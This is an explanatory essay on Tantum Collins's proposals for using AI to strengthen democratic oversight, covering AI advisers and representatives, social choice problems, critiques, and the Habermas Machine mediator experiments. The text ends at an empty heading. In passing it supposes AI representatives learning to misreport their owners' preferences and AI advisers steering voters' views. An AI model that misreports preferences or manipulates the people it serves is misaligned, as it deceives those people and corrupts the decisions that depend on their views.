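# Tantum Collins on AI and the future of democratic institutions

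## Who Tantum Collins is and why he thinks public oversight has fallen behind

Tantum "Teddy" Collins is a former DeepMind researcher and White House official who studies how artificial intelligence could change the way organisations and governments make decisions. In 2023 he argued that public oversight of democratic governments has not kept up with what they do. Governments do far more than they did a century or two ago, but citizens still guide them in much the same way, by voting every few years. AI could greatly expand what governments can do. Collins thinks it could also let citizens give governments much fuller guidance, though he doubts this will happen without deliberate effort.

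Collins wants popular sovereignty to keep pace with state capacity. Popular sovereignty is the principle that the public directs what the government does. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. Many writers use "state capacity" as a neutral term. As the Niskanen Center's *Good Data on Good Government* explains, a government could score high on it by carrying out ethnic cleansing efficiently.

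### Career

Collins came to AI from the study of organisations. He took degrees in global affairs, international relations and the philosophy of science, according to *Tantum Collins*, a biography from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was a fellow. He wrote the bestseller *Team of Teams* with the retired US general Stanley McChrystal, about how the Joint Special Operations Command reorganised while fighting Al Qaeda in Iraq.

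He then spent five years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By his own account, he knew almost nothing about AI when he arrived. He eventually led a team called Meta-Research, which used machine learning to help run the laboratory. Collins described the work in a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*. One colleague built a tool that inferred each researcher's interests from project-management data, compared them with newly released papers, and recommended the closest matches. Another tool paired people for lunch. Researchers often clicked through to the recommended papers, but Collins could not tell whether the lunches did any good.

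Collins also sees the problem behind both tools in politics. When an organization grows from a few dozen people to a thousand, colleagues no longer know who is working on what, so they sit through irrelevant meetings and miss memos they need. Collins thinks large democracies lose detail about their citizens in the same way, and he calls machine learning "scalable nuance" because it might preserve that detail in large groups.

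Collins worked on AI and national security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from 2021 to 2022. *Tantum Collins*, a profile published by GovAI, a research organisation he was affiliated with, lists him at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for 2023–24. In the interview, published in October 2023, he said he had tentatively accepted an academic fellowship to study machine learning and democracy, but was about to return to the White House for another AI post instead. He spoke as a private citizen, and his views there are not US government policy.

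The post was Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*. In a profile reproduced in FounderLodge's *Inherent* (2026), Collins says he served in government from 2021 to 2025, where his work included helping to establish the US AI Safety Institute and co-writing the country's first national security memorandum on AI. He is now chief executive of Inherent, a London company building AI for scientific discovery. Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026) reported its launch in May 2026.

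His argument about democracy still dates from 2023. The later profile mentions an interest in how AI can strengthen democratic processes but gives no detail. The institutions he discussed on a 2026 podcast from Radical Ventures, one of Inherent's investors, were companies. He talked about how to rebuild a firm around AI without making work worse for its employees.

### More decisions, the same vote

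Collins begins his argument by noting that governments have taken on much more over time, which he regards as mostly a good thing. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that eighteenth-century governments knew little about what went on outside their capitals, and that nobody expected them to run schools, healthcare or a welfare state, because they could not have done it.

Over the same period, Collins says, the guidance voters provide has stayed roughly constant, because people vote about as often as they used to, on ballots that hold about as much information. His rule of thumb is to compare the number of decisions a government makes with the richness of the binding information the public provides for them. As governments make more decisions with roughly the same information, each decision rests on less public direction. In that sense, he says, existing democracies have already lost some oversight.

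Old law makes the shortage worse. A legislature can reconsider only a small part of the statute book each year, so most of the rules in force reflect what earlier generations wanted. A state could avoid this by having very few laws and passing them again every year, but then it could not do most of what modern citizens expect of it. Proposals to make laws expire automatically run into the same limit, because legislators would have to find time to renew those laws.

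AI could help governments predict events, process data, monitor people and manage complicated systems that they have so far left alone. It could also help citizens express what they want more fully and more often. Collins does not expect state capacity and public guidance to grow together by default. He says extra state capacity could be "great" or "awful" depending on whether public guidance grows with it, so he wants deliberate research on strengthening that guidance. He does not predict that the United States or Britain will slide into autocracy in the medium term. He worries more that they will miss chances to make their governments both more effective and more democratic. For the world at large, he worries about autocratic lock-in, in which autocratic rule becomes very hard to reverse.

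Collins compares the problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A slightly wrong goal does little damage in a weak system but may do enormous damage in a very capable one, so getting the goal right matters more as capability rises. Collins applies the same reasoning to the state. He also connects it to the much older principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different aims or incomplete instructions. For example, a manager who rewards staff for the number of reports they write encourages them to write many, whether or not the reports are useful. Governments create incentives of this kind for their departments, as elections do for governments.

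The comparison explains why capability without guidance is dangerous, but it is less useful for working out what good guidance would be, because a public does not have a goal as a single employer might. Its millions of members disagree, and any claim that a government follows "the popular will" depends on some rule for combining their wishes. Collins acknowledges this and lists candidates: satisfy the median voter, raise average welfare, or enact only what has broad consensus. These rules can lead to different policies even when people's preferences are the same.

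Economists had already made a similar argument from history. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016), in *Paths to Inclusive Political Institutions*, contend that a capable state with widely shared political power emerges when capacity and the distribution of power increase in balance, and they draw on ancient Athens and early modern England. This lends some support to Collins's concern with balance. But they argue that power has to keep up with the state, whereas Collins argues that information does. The difference matters because a well-informed government may still do as it likes.

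His version also differs from a later warning by Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, with which Collins was affiliated. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth (2025) argues that interactions among AI agents will grow exponentially while the capacity to govern them grows only linearly. She fears that institutions will be too weak to constrain AI, whereas Collins fears that AI will make states strong while the public still has only its old means of directing them.

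### Designing a government for Mars

To think about what those means could be, Collins imagines a hundred or so people on the first ship to settle Mars, with all of today's technology and no constitution, and asks what government they would design. The exercise separates the features of democracy that people value in themselves from those they adopted because messages once travelled by horse.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier has used much the same device. In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (Schneier, 2023), he describes representative government as a "hack" around the technological limits of the past and recounts a December 2022 workshop on what might replace or supplement it. In *Reimagining Democracy* (Schneier, 2025), he imagines the founders on an alien planet and doubts that they would choose today's systems.

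Collins developed his version in *Democracy on Mars*, a series of online essays that he left incomplete. *Democracy on Mars 3*, on new tools for popular sovereignty, is full length. It describes the fourth essay, on new tools for state capacity, as a preview still under construction, so readers have to rely on brief remarks in the interview for that half of the argument. *Democracy on Mars 5* is also a short preview, listing philosophical questions with a paragraph on each.

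Mars is a convenient place for a new democracy because the settlers are rich and have no entrenched parties or long history of suspicion about who counts the votes. Collins acknowledges this. The third essay considers whether people could build a society in which such tools worked, given technology that will exist soon. It leaves aside whether the tools would work on Earth today, and advises against internet voting with current technology. In the interview, his preferred image for real countries was an old building with a modern addition, like the Reichstag in Berlin, where most of the structure stays as it was.

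### How much a ballot carries

The third essay begins its case with the example of friends planning a trip. They differ over budget, dates and food, and a short conversation sorts out which constraints are firm and which are flexible. A series of votes would do this badly, because a vote records which option someone prefers but not why, how strongly, or what they would give up to get it.

Political theorists call the conversational method deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may revise their views before deciding. Some governments use it through citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot to study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Collins puts the practical limit on group size at a few dozen people, particularly if everyone is to have an equal hearing. Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, adds that deliberation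 also runs into limits as issues become more complex. Ballots work for millions and give everyone the same weight, so Collins treats them as the least bad option that older technology allowed. He describes them as lossy compression, meaning that they shrink a message by permanently discarding part of it.

Information theory measures how much a message conveys in bits, according to how many possibilities the message distinguishes. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, and a choice among five carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A voter who ranks all five chooses one of 120 possible orders, which carries about 6.9 bits. When Collins says in the interview that a ballot conveys "one or two bits", he means a single contest with a few candidates.

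Actual votes can carry less information than these figures, because people are predictable. If an observer can say with 90% confidence which of two parties someone will support, that person's vote carries only about 0.47 bits. But a ballot paper with ten separate two-way contests can carry up to 10 bits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government makes 1,000 decisions between elections and a successor a few generations later makes 10,000, while each voter still picks one candidate out of five. Guidance per decision falls tenfold, from about 0.0023 bits per voter to 0.00023. Having voters rank all five candidates would only triple it. To restore the old ratio, each voter would need to make ten five-way choices or rank eleven candidates. This may help explain why Collins looks beyond better ballots to ordinary language, where a few sentences about taxes and schools can distinguish far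 more positions than any ballot people would be willing to fill in.

A speaker in a transcript from PDIS, a Taiwanese government site, also says that voting conveys a few bits of information per person, and adds that it happens only once every four years. So a voter who changes her mind six months after an election has to wait for the next one to say so.

### Whether bits measure control

The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how much voters say, and the worry that prompted it was about whether governments have to act on what voters say. An opinion poll with a hundred yes-or-no questions could carry up to 100 bits per person without obliging anyone to do anything. Collins himself notes in a footnote that representatives can learn a lot from polls and conversations, but that this information does not bind them as an election does, and that dictators run polls too. An AI system could therefore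 record every citizen's hopes in great detail and add nothing to public control if ministers remained free to ignore the results.

Governments also face constraints besides elections. Courts strike down their decisions, legislatures refuse them money, parties remove their leaders, and protests make some policies too difficult to pursue. Collins mentions petitions, lawsuits and protest, but objects that they favour people with money, lawyers and a familiarity with official procedure. He is right about the inequality, but a court order binds a government whoever could afford to seek it, so a ratio based on votes alone exaggerates how free governments are between elections. The ratio also ignores that far more people can vote now than in 1800, even if each ballot may convey no more than it did then.

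Decisions are also hard to count. A single pension law produces millions of payments, few of which need fresh instructions from the public. Elections also work partly as a threat. A minister who fears losing office has reason to consider how voters would react to all 10,000 decisions, including those no voter has mentioned, so one bit of information from a vote can influence many decisions. But the threat only affects decisions that voters might notice, and a government that does ten times as much will do more that goes unnoticed. Collins's claim therefore seems easier to defend if it says only that public attention has not grown with the work of government, even if nobody can convincingly measure the gap.

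*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, challenges the starting point by arguing that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on deliberation and on choosing citizens by lot. It says researchers should look at enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A union or a neighbourhood association can press a demand for years, and collecting richer preferences from each citizen separately would not create such a group.

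Collins himself has doubts about the information-theoretic picture. He told Wiblin that his "inner techno-optimist" likes its elegance while his "inner pragmatist" finds it horrifying. He also said that treating democracy as the fuller capture of preferences is almost certainly reductive. He planned a year of research to reconcile those reactions. The fifth Mars essay adds that most conceptions of democracy also include human rights, minority rights and individual freedoms, which sometimes exist to stop a majority from getting what it has clearly asked for.

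Another limitation of bits is that they measure only the number of options a voter can choose among, not what those options contain. A voter can use a single bit to choose between two 200-page manifestos, settling many questions at once on terms that party officials wrote. Collins calls this the power of agenda-setting. Better advice on how to fill in a ballot would leave that power with party officials, so his bolder proposals would have AI systems draft policy directly from citizens' preferences.

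## Three roles for AI between citizens and government

Collins sets out three designs in the third Mars essay. An AI adviser would help a voter work out what she wants and how to vote for it. An AI representative would replace the ballot and act for her in making policy. A discussion system would let a very large number of people exchange views at once, and could work alongside either of the other two.

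### An adviser for each voter

The adviser would start with a conversation in which the voter can complain about potholes or reflect on the nature of liberty, without needing any policy vocabulary. Suppose she wants lower taxes and better local schools. A questionnaire would only record both wishes, but Collins's adviser would point out the tension, bring in relevant research, and ask how much of one she would give up to get more of the other. It would also ask about her broader principles and look for conflicts between them and her views on particular policies. Collins likens this to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The adviser would then recommend a candidate or a policy.

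People already pay for this kind of help in other areas, such as medicine. A patient may want a non-invasive treatment with a fast recovery and few side effects. A good doctor explains that these goals conflict, finds out which matters most to the patient, and recommends a treatment. Few voters have anyone to do this for them on tax policy. There are websites that match voters with candidates, and Collins notes that some are widely trusted, but most are surveys, which people find boring.

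Under this design, votes would bind the government as they do today, but the adviser would spare voters the research that an informed vote demands. Collins thinks this answers the ancient complaint that the public knows too little to govern itself. He rejects the alternative of restricting the vote to the well informed, because even a voter who knows nothing about policy knows a lot about her own life, and leaders have little reason to heed people who cannot vote. But the adviser cannot pass on what it learns from the voter, so even after an hour's conversation she still picks from a list that someone else drew up.

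### Voting more often, or delegating the vote

Easier research would also make it practical to vote more often. Collins imagines a permanent network of secure machines, kept off the public internet and audited both on paper and electronically, that would make voting as easy as buying a coffee. Citizens could vote on individual bills as well as on representatives. They might vote often during a war or an economic crisis and leave decisions to the government in quiet years.

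Collins doubts that most people would enjoy this, since most don't bother to fill in online surveys. One remedy he considers is liquid democracy, in which a voter decides some questions directly, delegates others to someone she trusts, and can change the arrangement at any time. Someone who would now write to a legislator or join a march could instead take back her vote for that one decision. Her delegate, like an elected representative, might still misjudge or ignore her views.

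Optional voting could also add to the advantage that wealthier people already have in petitions and protest. Collins suggests paying people to take part, or weighting and sampling responses as pollsters do. Weighting would sacrifice the principle of one person, one vote, which he values in the ballot, because some people's votes might count 1.4 times. It could also make up for a shortage of young voters, but not for any differences of opinion between the young people who vote and those who don't.

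### Conversation or betting markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, another way to spare voters the research. Voters and their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. In one market they bet on what the measure will be if the policy passes, and in another on what it will be if the policy fails. Traders get their money back in the market whose condition isn't met. The government adopts the policy if traders expect welfare to be higher with it than without it.

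Collins objects that futarchy requires people to state their values separately from their factual beliefs, and he thinks the two are too mixed together for that. For example, a voter who says she wants less immigration may value that in itself, or she may care about her wages and believe that immigration lowers them. She may not know which. Collins suggests that a long conversation may be the most reliable way to find out.

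This is a fair criticism of asking voters to name a goal, but the adviser would then have to do the same sorting itself. It would also lack one of futarchy's strengths, which is that traders lose money if they are wrong about immigration and wages. The adviser would face no such penalty and may repeat its mistake to millions of voters. The two methods could perhaps work together, with conversations to draw out people's goals and markets to test the forecasts.

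### A representative that writes the law

The AI representative would learn from the same kind of conversation, and from passing remarks about a bad junction or the level of foreign aid. Some users might also let it see their location or sleep data, so it could tell whether a bike lane had changed their commute or a building site was keeping them awake. Collins concedes that this sounds "invasive and terrifying". The representatives would then deliberate with each other, search for policies that score well on some measure of collective well-being, and draft the law.

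In this role, AI drafts legislation that ties the government to what voters want. In the most radical version, AI replaces the work of human legislators altogether. In a milder version, legislators sign the bills and can veto bad ones. Collins expects this design to give every voter equal bargaining power, which voters lack now because their legislators differ in clout and skill. He also says it would "fully eliminate" the power of agenda-setting, because voters would no longer choose from options that other people wrote.

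That last claim goes too far. Someone still has to decide which measure of well-being the systems optimize, and that choice can matter more than the options on a ballot.

So far researchers have tried AI proxies only on a small scale. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and 21 colleagues, including Collins, describe a successful pilot in which AI agents stood in for the people concerned in votes on how to allocate food. They add that using such proxies in high-stakes settings remains controversial.

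### A discussion among very many people

The adviser and the representative both deal with citizens one at a time. In the discussion system, people would write statements in their own words and respond to other people's. Software would translate between languages, rephrase an argument in terms familiar to a particular reader, check facts during a dispute, and look for common ground. The platform Pol.is already does part of this. Its users write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software finds the statements with the widest agreement.

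This would remove the limit of a few dozen people in a conversation and let citizens give reasons, which a ballot doesn't allow. It could also give each person's contribution a measured, equal weight, whereas forceful people often dominate an ordinary conversation. But Collins describes no step that would make the result binding. A government could ignore it unless officials promised in advance to act on it or the participants went on to vote.

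Collins includes the design because he thinks the other two neglect part of democracy's purpose, which is to bring communities together and build a shared identity and mutual respect. In his view, a platform for isolated individuals would not do this. He writes that AI representatives would go a long way towards achieving democracy if it were only a way to aggregate preferences and produce the greatest average utility.

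The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts that better discussion addresses the main problem either. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, on the blog Programmable Mutter, he describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which good institutions can moderate but not replace with disinterested debate. For example, a landlord and a tenant may still want different rents even if they understand each other perfectly.

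### Three voters and three winners

Suppose the technology works perfectly, and an AI system knows exactly how much each of three voters likes each of three policies.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy C | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Voters 1 and 2 both prefer A to B and A to C, so A beats each rival by two votes to one. C has the highest average. B gives the worst-off voter the best result, so it wins under the maximin rule, which Collins mentions as one option. More interviews with these voters would not settle which policy to adopt, because someone still has to choose a social choice rule, which turns individual preferences into a collective choice.

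The same thing happens when voters only rank their options. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example in which four voters prefer a to b to c, two prefer b to c to a, and one prefers c to b to a. Option a has the most first choices, but b wins by 9 points to 8 if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one.

Another problem with averaging is that the scale of each person's scores is arbitrary. Collins says in a footnote that he means "utility" in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the mathematician and the economist who showed how to put numbers on one person's preferences by looking at that person's choices between gambles. Voter 3's scores of 0, 5 and 10 mean that she would be equally happy with B for certain or with a coin toss between A and C. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would describe the same preferences. In general, if *u*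 is a valid set of scores for a person, so is *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers.

The choice of scale makes no difference to voter 3, but it can change the average. If her scores become 0, 0.5 and 1 while the others stay the same, the averages are 4.7 for A, 3.5 for B and 3 for C. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. The maximin winner also changes from B to C.

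An average therefore means something only if one point represents the same amount for every voter, and choices between gambles cannot establish that it does. A designer could decree that it does, for example by rescaling everyone's scores so that a favourite policy counts as 1 and a least favourite as 0. A would then win with an average of 0.67, against 0.5 for C. But this would give voter 1, whose original scores are only two points apart, as much influence as voter 3, whose scores are ten points apart. That may well be fair, as one person, one vote is fair, but it is a decision about equality that the designer cannot derive from anything voters say.

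Two theorems in *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, set more general limits. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one voter a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any non-dictatorial rule for picking one winner from three or more possible outcomes will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting her preferences. In the table, voters 1 and 2 could each claim to rate A at 10 and C at 0, which would give A the highest average. AI representatives that bargain hard for their owners might learn to misreport preferences too.

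Collins accepts that no system can satisfy every reasonable requirement, and points out that people vote anyway. But in an ordinary vote, everyone can at least see which rule applies.

### Trusting a result nobody can recount

Interpretability is how far people can understand why a system produced its result. Ballots do very well on this because most people grasp that the candidate with the most crosses wins, though Collins notes that even ranked-choice voting confuses some people. An AI system that works from conversations might serve voters better but leave them unable to follow how it reached a decision. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Collins says a disappointed voter could easily complain that the system had not listened. Wiblin asks how anyone would know if someone had replaced it with a machine that let people talk at length and then always gave the same answer.

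Collins sees some reason for hope, because people board planes and rely on supply chains they do not understand. He suspects that comfort with a complicated tool depends more on trust in society generally than on the tool. In the fifth Mars essay, he adds that there are many kinds of interpretability and better interfaces and testing could make machine learning feel less alien.

The comparison with planes is weak in one respect. Everyone can see when a plane has crashed, but perhaps nobody would notice if an AI representative wrote a tax law that misread what voters wanted. Even a suspicious voter would struggle to prove the mistake, since different rules for turning the same preferences into law can justify different results.

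### Whose wishes count, and which ones

An adviser that points out a contradiction can easily influence how the voter resolves it. The voter who wants lower taxes and better schools may end up favouring higher taxes if the conversation starts with run-down classrooms, and lower taxes if it starts with her household bills. Collins doubts that, even in theory, there is a clear test for where help ends and persuasion begins. Summerfield and colleagues review experiments in which short conversations with chatbots changed people's political views.

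The problem is worse for an AI representative, because it acts on its conclusions. Collins asks whether it should pursue what a person wants now, what would be good for her in the long run, or what a more enlightened version of her would want. A voter might oppose a sugar tax that her representative predicts she will be grateful for in ten years. If the representative supports the tax, it overrules her while acting in her name. Collins sees a minor advantage in representatives being able to read classified documents and decide as the voter probably would if she had read them. However, she would have no way to check whether her representative had decided as she would.

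Better elicitation also gives a reason to reconsider who gets a vote. Children are often excluded on the grounds that they do not know enough about policy, but this matters less if voters need only describe their lives and wishes. Collins suggests that non-citizen residents could have a say on some decisions and not others. He also considers representation for animals, rivers and future generations, which he admits would involve a lot of guesswork but "might be better than nothing". Unlike children, people who do not yet exist could not tell the system that it had misunderstood them, so anyone who speaks for them is guessing at their interests. The weight of their votes would also be arbitrary. If each future person counted as much as each living one, they might outvote the living on everything.

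Schneier takes the question of weight further and asks whether younger people, or older people, should have a more powerful vote than everyone else.

AI could in principle keep revising the whole body of law as citizens die or move away, so that the law reflected only the wishes of the people now living under it. Collins doubts that this is obviously desirable, and notes that people have defended respecting the wishes of the dead for reasons other than legislatures' limited time to revise old laws. One reason is stability. People save for retirement on the assumption that pension law will not change every month, and constitutional rights protect minorities partly because today's majority cannot quickly remove them.

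The fifth essay also asks how far a more capable state should reach into private life, and which decisions belong to local communities. Collins imagines each person living under a unique combination of rights and obligations. He offers few answers, but argues that distance and cost used to settle many of these questions, and that people would now have to choose the answers deliberately.

### Keeping language models out of the final decision

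*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the AI representative. It proposes keeping large language models, the technology behind chatbots, out of formal democratic decisions and using them to strengthen public debate.

Lazar and Manuali's case rests largely on the need to give citizens with conflicting interests a reason to accept decisions they dislike. A majority vote gives the losers a reason, because they can understand the procedure and see that they lost. A language model that reads everyone's views and writes a compromise does not, because it might write a different compromise if run again, nobody can inspect how it weighed the views, and an interested party may have planted text to steer it. Lazar and Manuali don't raise this objection to computers that apply a published voting formula, because anyone can check the result.

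They then suppose that AI representatives predict their owners' judgements accurately, and grant that this could improve on politicians, who often represent voters badly. But citizens who delegate politics to software do not develop civic virtue or change their minds by meeting people who disagree with them. Software that works only from existing preferences may also miss the new ideas that political leaders sometimes bring.

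The argument about losers is strongest when a language model combines everyone's preferences. A more modest design could avoid much of it. Each AI representative could vote yes or no on a published bill, its owner could see and overrule that vote, and officials could count the votes as usual. The losers could then ask for a recount. But somebody would have to write the bill, and that person would set the agenda. Collins's representative avoids a fixed ballot by drafting law directly from millions of people's preferences, but this also makes it very hard to check.

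The argument about participation is less decisive, since citizens already delegate nearly all lawmaking. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, accept that democracy needs both participation and delegation. But they conclude that setting the agenda, forming the public's will and making the final choice lose their worth if people outsource them. Elected legislators do much of this work today, but voters can question and remove them.

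Revel and Pénigaud also reject binding decisions by AI. They argue that a language model cannot take moral responsibility for a decision, and that people find it hard to contest the judgement of a system they believe is wiser than they are. They also see a danger in perfect representation, because a government that could claim to embody exactly what the people want might use that claim to silence its opponents. They would have people make the decisions, using AI summaries of public opinion as a guide.

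These objections rule out an AI representative that writes binding law. They also weaken the case for the milder version, because legislators with only a veto would still depend on a model to set the agenda. An AI adviser is still acceptable, as long as the voter makes the final choice and the vote count stays public. Lazar and Manuali themselves favour using language models to help citizens find information and get personalised advice. The discussion system can still help people explore each other's views, but it shouldn't be used to settle disputes. Lazar and Manuali expect only modest benefits from AI facilitators, because they think people compromise more readily face to face and because the main obstacle is that too few citizens are willing to spend time deliberating.

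Collins himself concedes that AI representatives would be harder to understand than ballots, that a central system could become a single point of failure, and that democracy involves more than adding up preferences. Still, he asked in the interview whether a society might use such tools "a bit", with some experiments and other institutions alongside. Lazar and Manuali also think an experiment with AI representatives would be worth running, although the idea seems bad to them on first principles.

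## What cooperative AI research and tests of AI mediators show

Before he wrote about Mars, Collins worked on cooperation between people and machines. At DeepMind he co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field of research on how AI can help people, machines and institutions achieve joint gains. He later co-wrote, with eleven others, a paper on a large experiment with an AI mediator, a system that drafts statements a group of people with different views might accept. Both papers are relevant to his 2023 proposals, although neither includes a test of a system that votes or makes law for anyone.

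### What cooperation requires

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. A car has to understand that a pedestrian staring at a phone may not have seen it. It needs communication to interpret a police officer's wave or to warn the cars behind about debris. Commitment matters when it needs to cross a busy lane, because another driver may make room only if the car can credibly commit to not staying there. An institution such as a congestion charge can change every driver's incentives at once.

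The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows why commitment needs institutions. Each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If one player can bind herself to match the other's choice, the other does best by cooperating. Few people can make such a promise believable on their own, so most rely on contracts, courts and reputations.

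Voting rules fit this account because they let a group settle on one choice without fighting over it. A mediator fits because each side may tell a trusted third party things it would not tell the other. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss mechanism design, the search for rules under which people gain nothing by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this is impossible in general, but some rules achieve it for particular kinds of question. For example, three voters want tax rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and each prefers a rate closer to her own. If the rule picks the middle figure, 30% wins, and the voter who wants 40% gains nothing by asking for 70%. If the rule takes the average, the same lie raises the rate from 30% to the 40% she wants. The middle-figure rule works because the options lie along a line, but packages covering tax, schools and housing usually have no middle option.

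One passage in the 2020 paper comes close to Collins's later argument. According to the passage, most research on voting represents people's preferences as rankings or scores, whereas the platform Pol.is also uses opinions in ordinary language. Machine learning might improve the results of democratic procedures but make them harder to understand. This raises the question of whether people value the procedures for their results or for their simplicity. Collins raised the same trade-off in 2023, but the 2020 paper has eight authors, so any connection between it and his proposals is inferred from the resemblance.

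Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation can do harm. Firms that cooperate on prices, for example, harm their customers. The abilities that help people cooperate can also help them coerce others. Someone who understands what a rival wants also knows what to threaten, and being able to make believable promises usually means being able to make believable threats. Cooperation itself often involves coercion, because contracts work partly through the threat of punishment for breaking them.

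They nonetheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. One reason is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. This depends on both sides improving, so it would not hold if a government learned in detail what each citizen wants and fears while citizens learned nothing comparable about the government. An AI representative would collect that kind of detail about citizens.

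### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI mediator they built called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The paper credits Collins with work on the methodology. The system does part of what his large discussion system would do, but its users never talk to one another. It copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

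A group of about five people starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion, and the opinions average 65 words. A language model reads them and drafts 16 candidate group statements. A smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank all 16. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It runs this process several times to produce a few statements, which the participants then rank themselves.

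The statement that wins this real vote goes back to the group, and each participant privately writes a criticism of it. The models then draft revised statements and simulate elections again, with the criticisms as added input. Participants rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the winning revision or the original winner. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins, and a further rule deals with cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparing pairs is useful because a language model may draft the same idea several times. For example, three of five people might favour a compromise and two a plain yes, when the model has drafted three near-identical versions of the compromise. If people could name only their favourite, each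 version might get one vote and the plain yes would win with two. In head-to-head comparisons, every version beats the plain yes three to two.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues described a predecessor that used welfare scores instead of rankings and combined them by rules ranging from equal weighting to maximin. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that this raises the problem of comparing how strongly different people feel. Rankings avoid that problem but, like ballots, leave out strength of feeling.

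### Results in groups of five

The 2024 study involved 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received instructions and a cash bonus for each winning statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

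A separate panel of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The comparison covered only opening statements, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs after criticism. The machine therefore has a modest lead over motivated amateurs. Its larger advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

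Criticism improved the statements. In the three main samples, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether participants simply liked a text they had worked on, the researchers ran another test with 245 people, in which a version of the machine wrote some of the new statements without access to the criticisms. Participants still ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

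Groups also came to agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by 6 to 9 points on average. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60, so the change was roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one sample, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

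In a control experiment, 372 people rated one another's written opinions without seeing any group statement. Their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was evidently not enough to increase it. These people did not talk to each other either, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI mediator works better than an ordinary conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure contributed more than the AI did.

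The researchers tested whose views the machine's statements favoured by using software that converts text into coordinates, then measuring where each statement lay between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the opening statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so a dissenter's objection might appear in the final statement even though fewer people now shared her view.

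### A virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers then tried the machine on a citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the non-profit Sortition Foundation recruited to match the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 to consider nine questions. Agreement rose as it had before, and on five of the questions opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups.

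| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. This analysis was exploratory too. The assembly also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that a real one normally includes. The machine cannot check facts, so if five people share a mistake, it may write an agreeable statement that repeats the mistake.

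The researchers tested whether political bias in the model could explain these shifts. They found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved. That is reassuring about this mediator, but the experiment did not include one whose operator wanted a particular answer.

### Participation, equality and deliberation together

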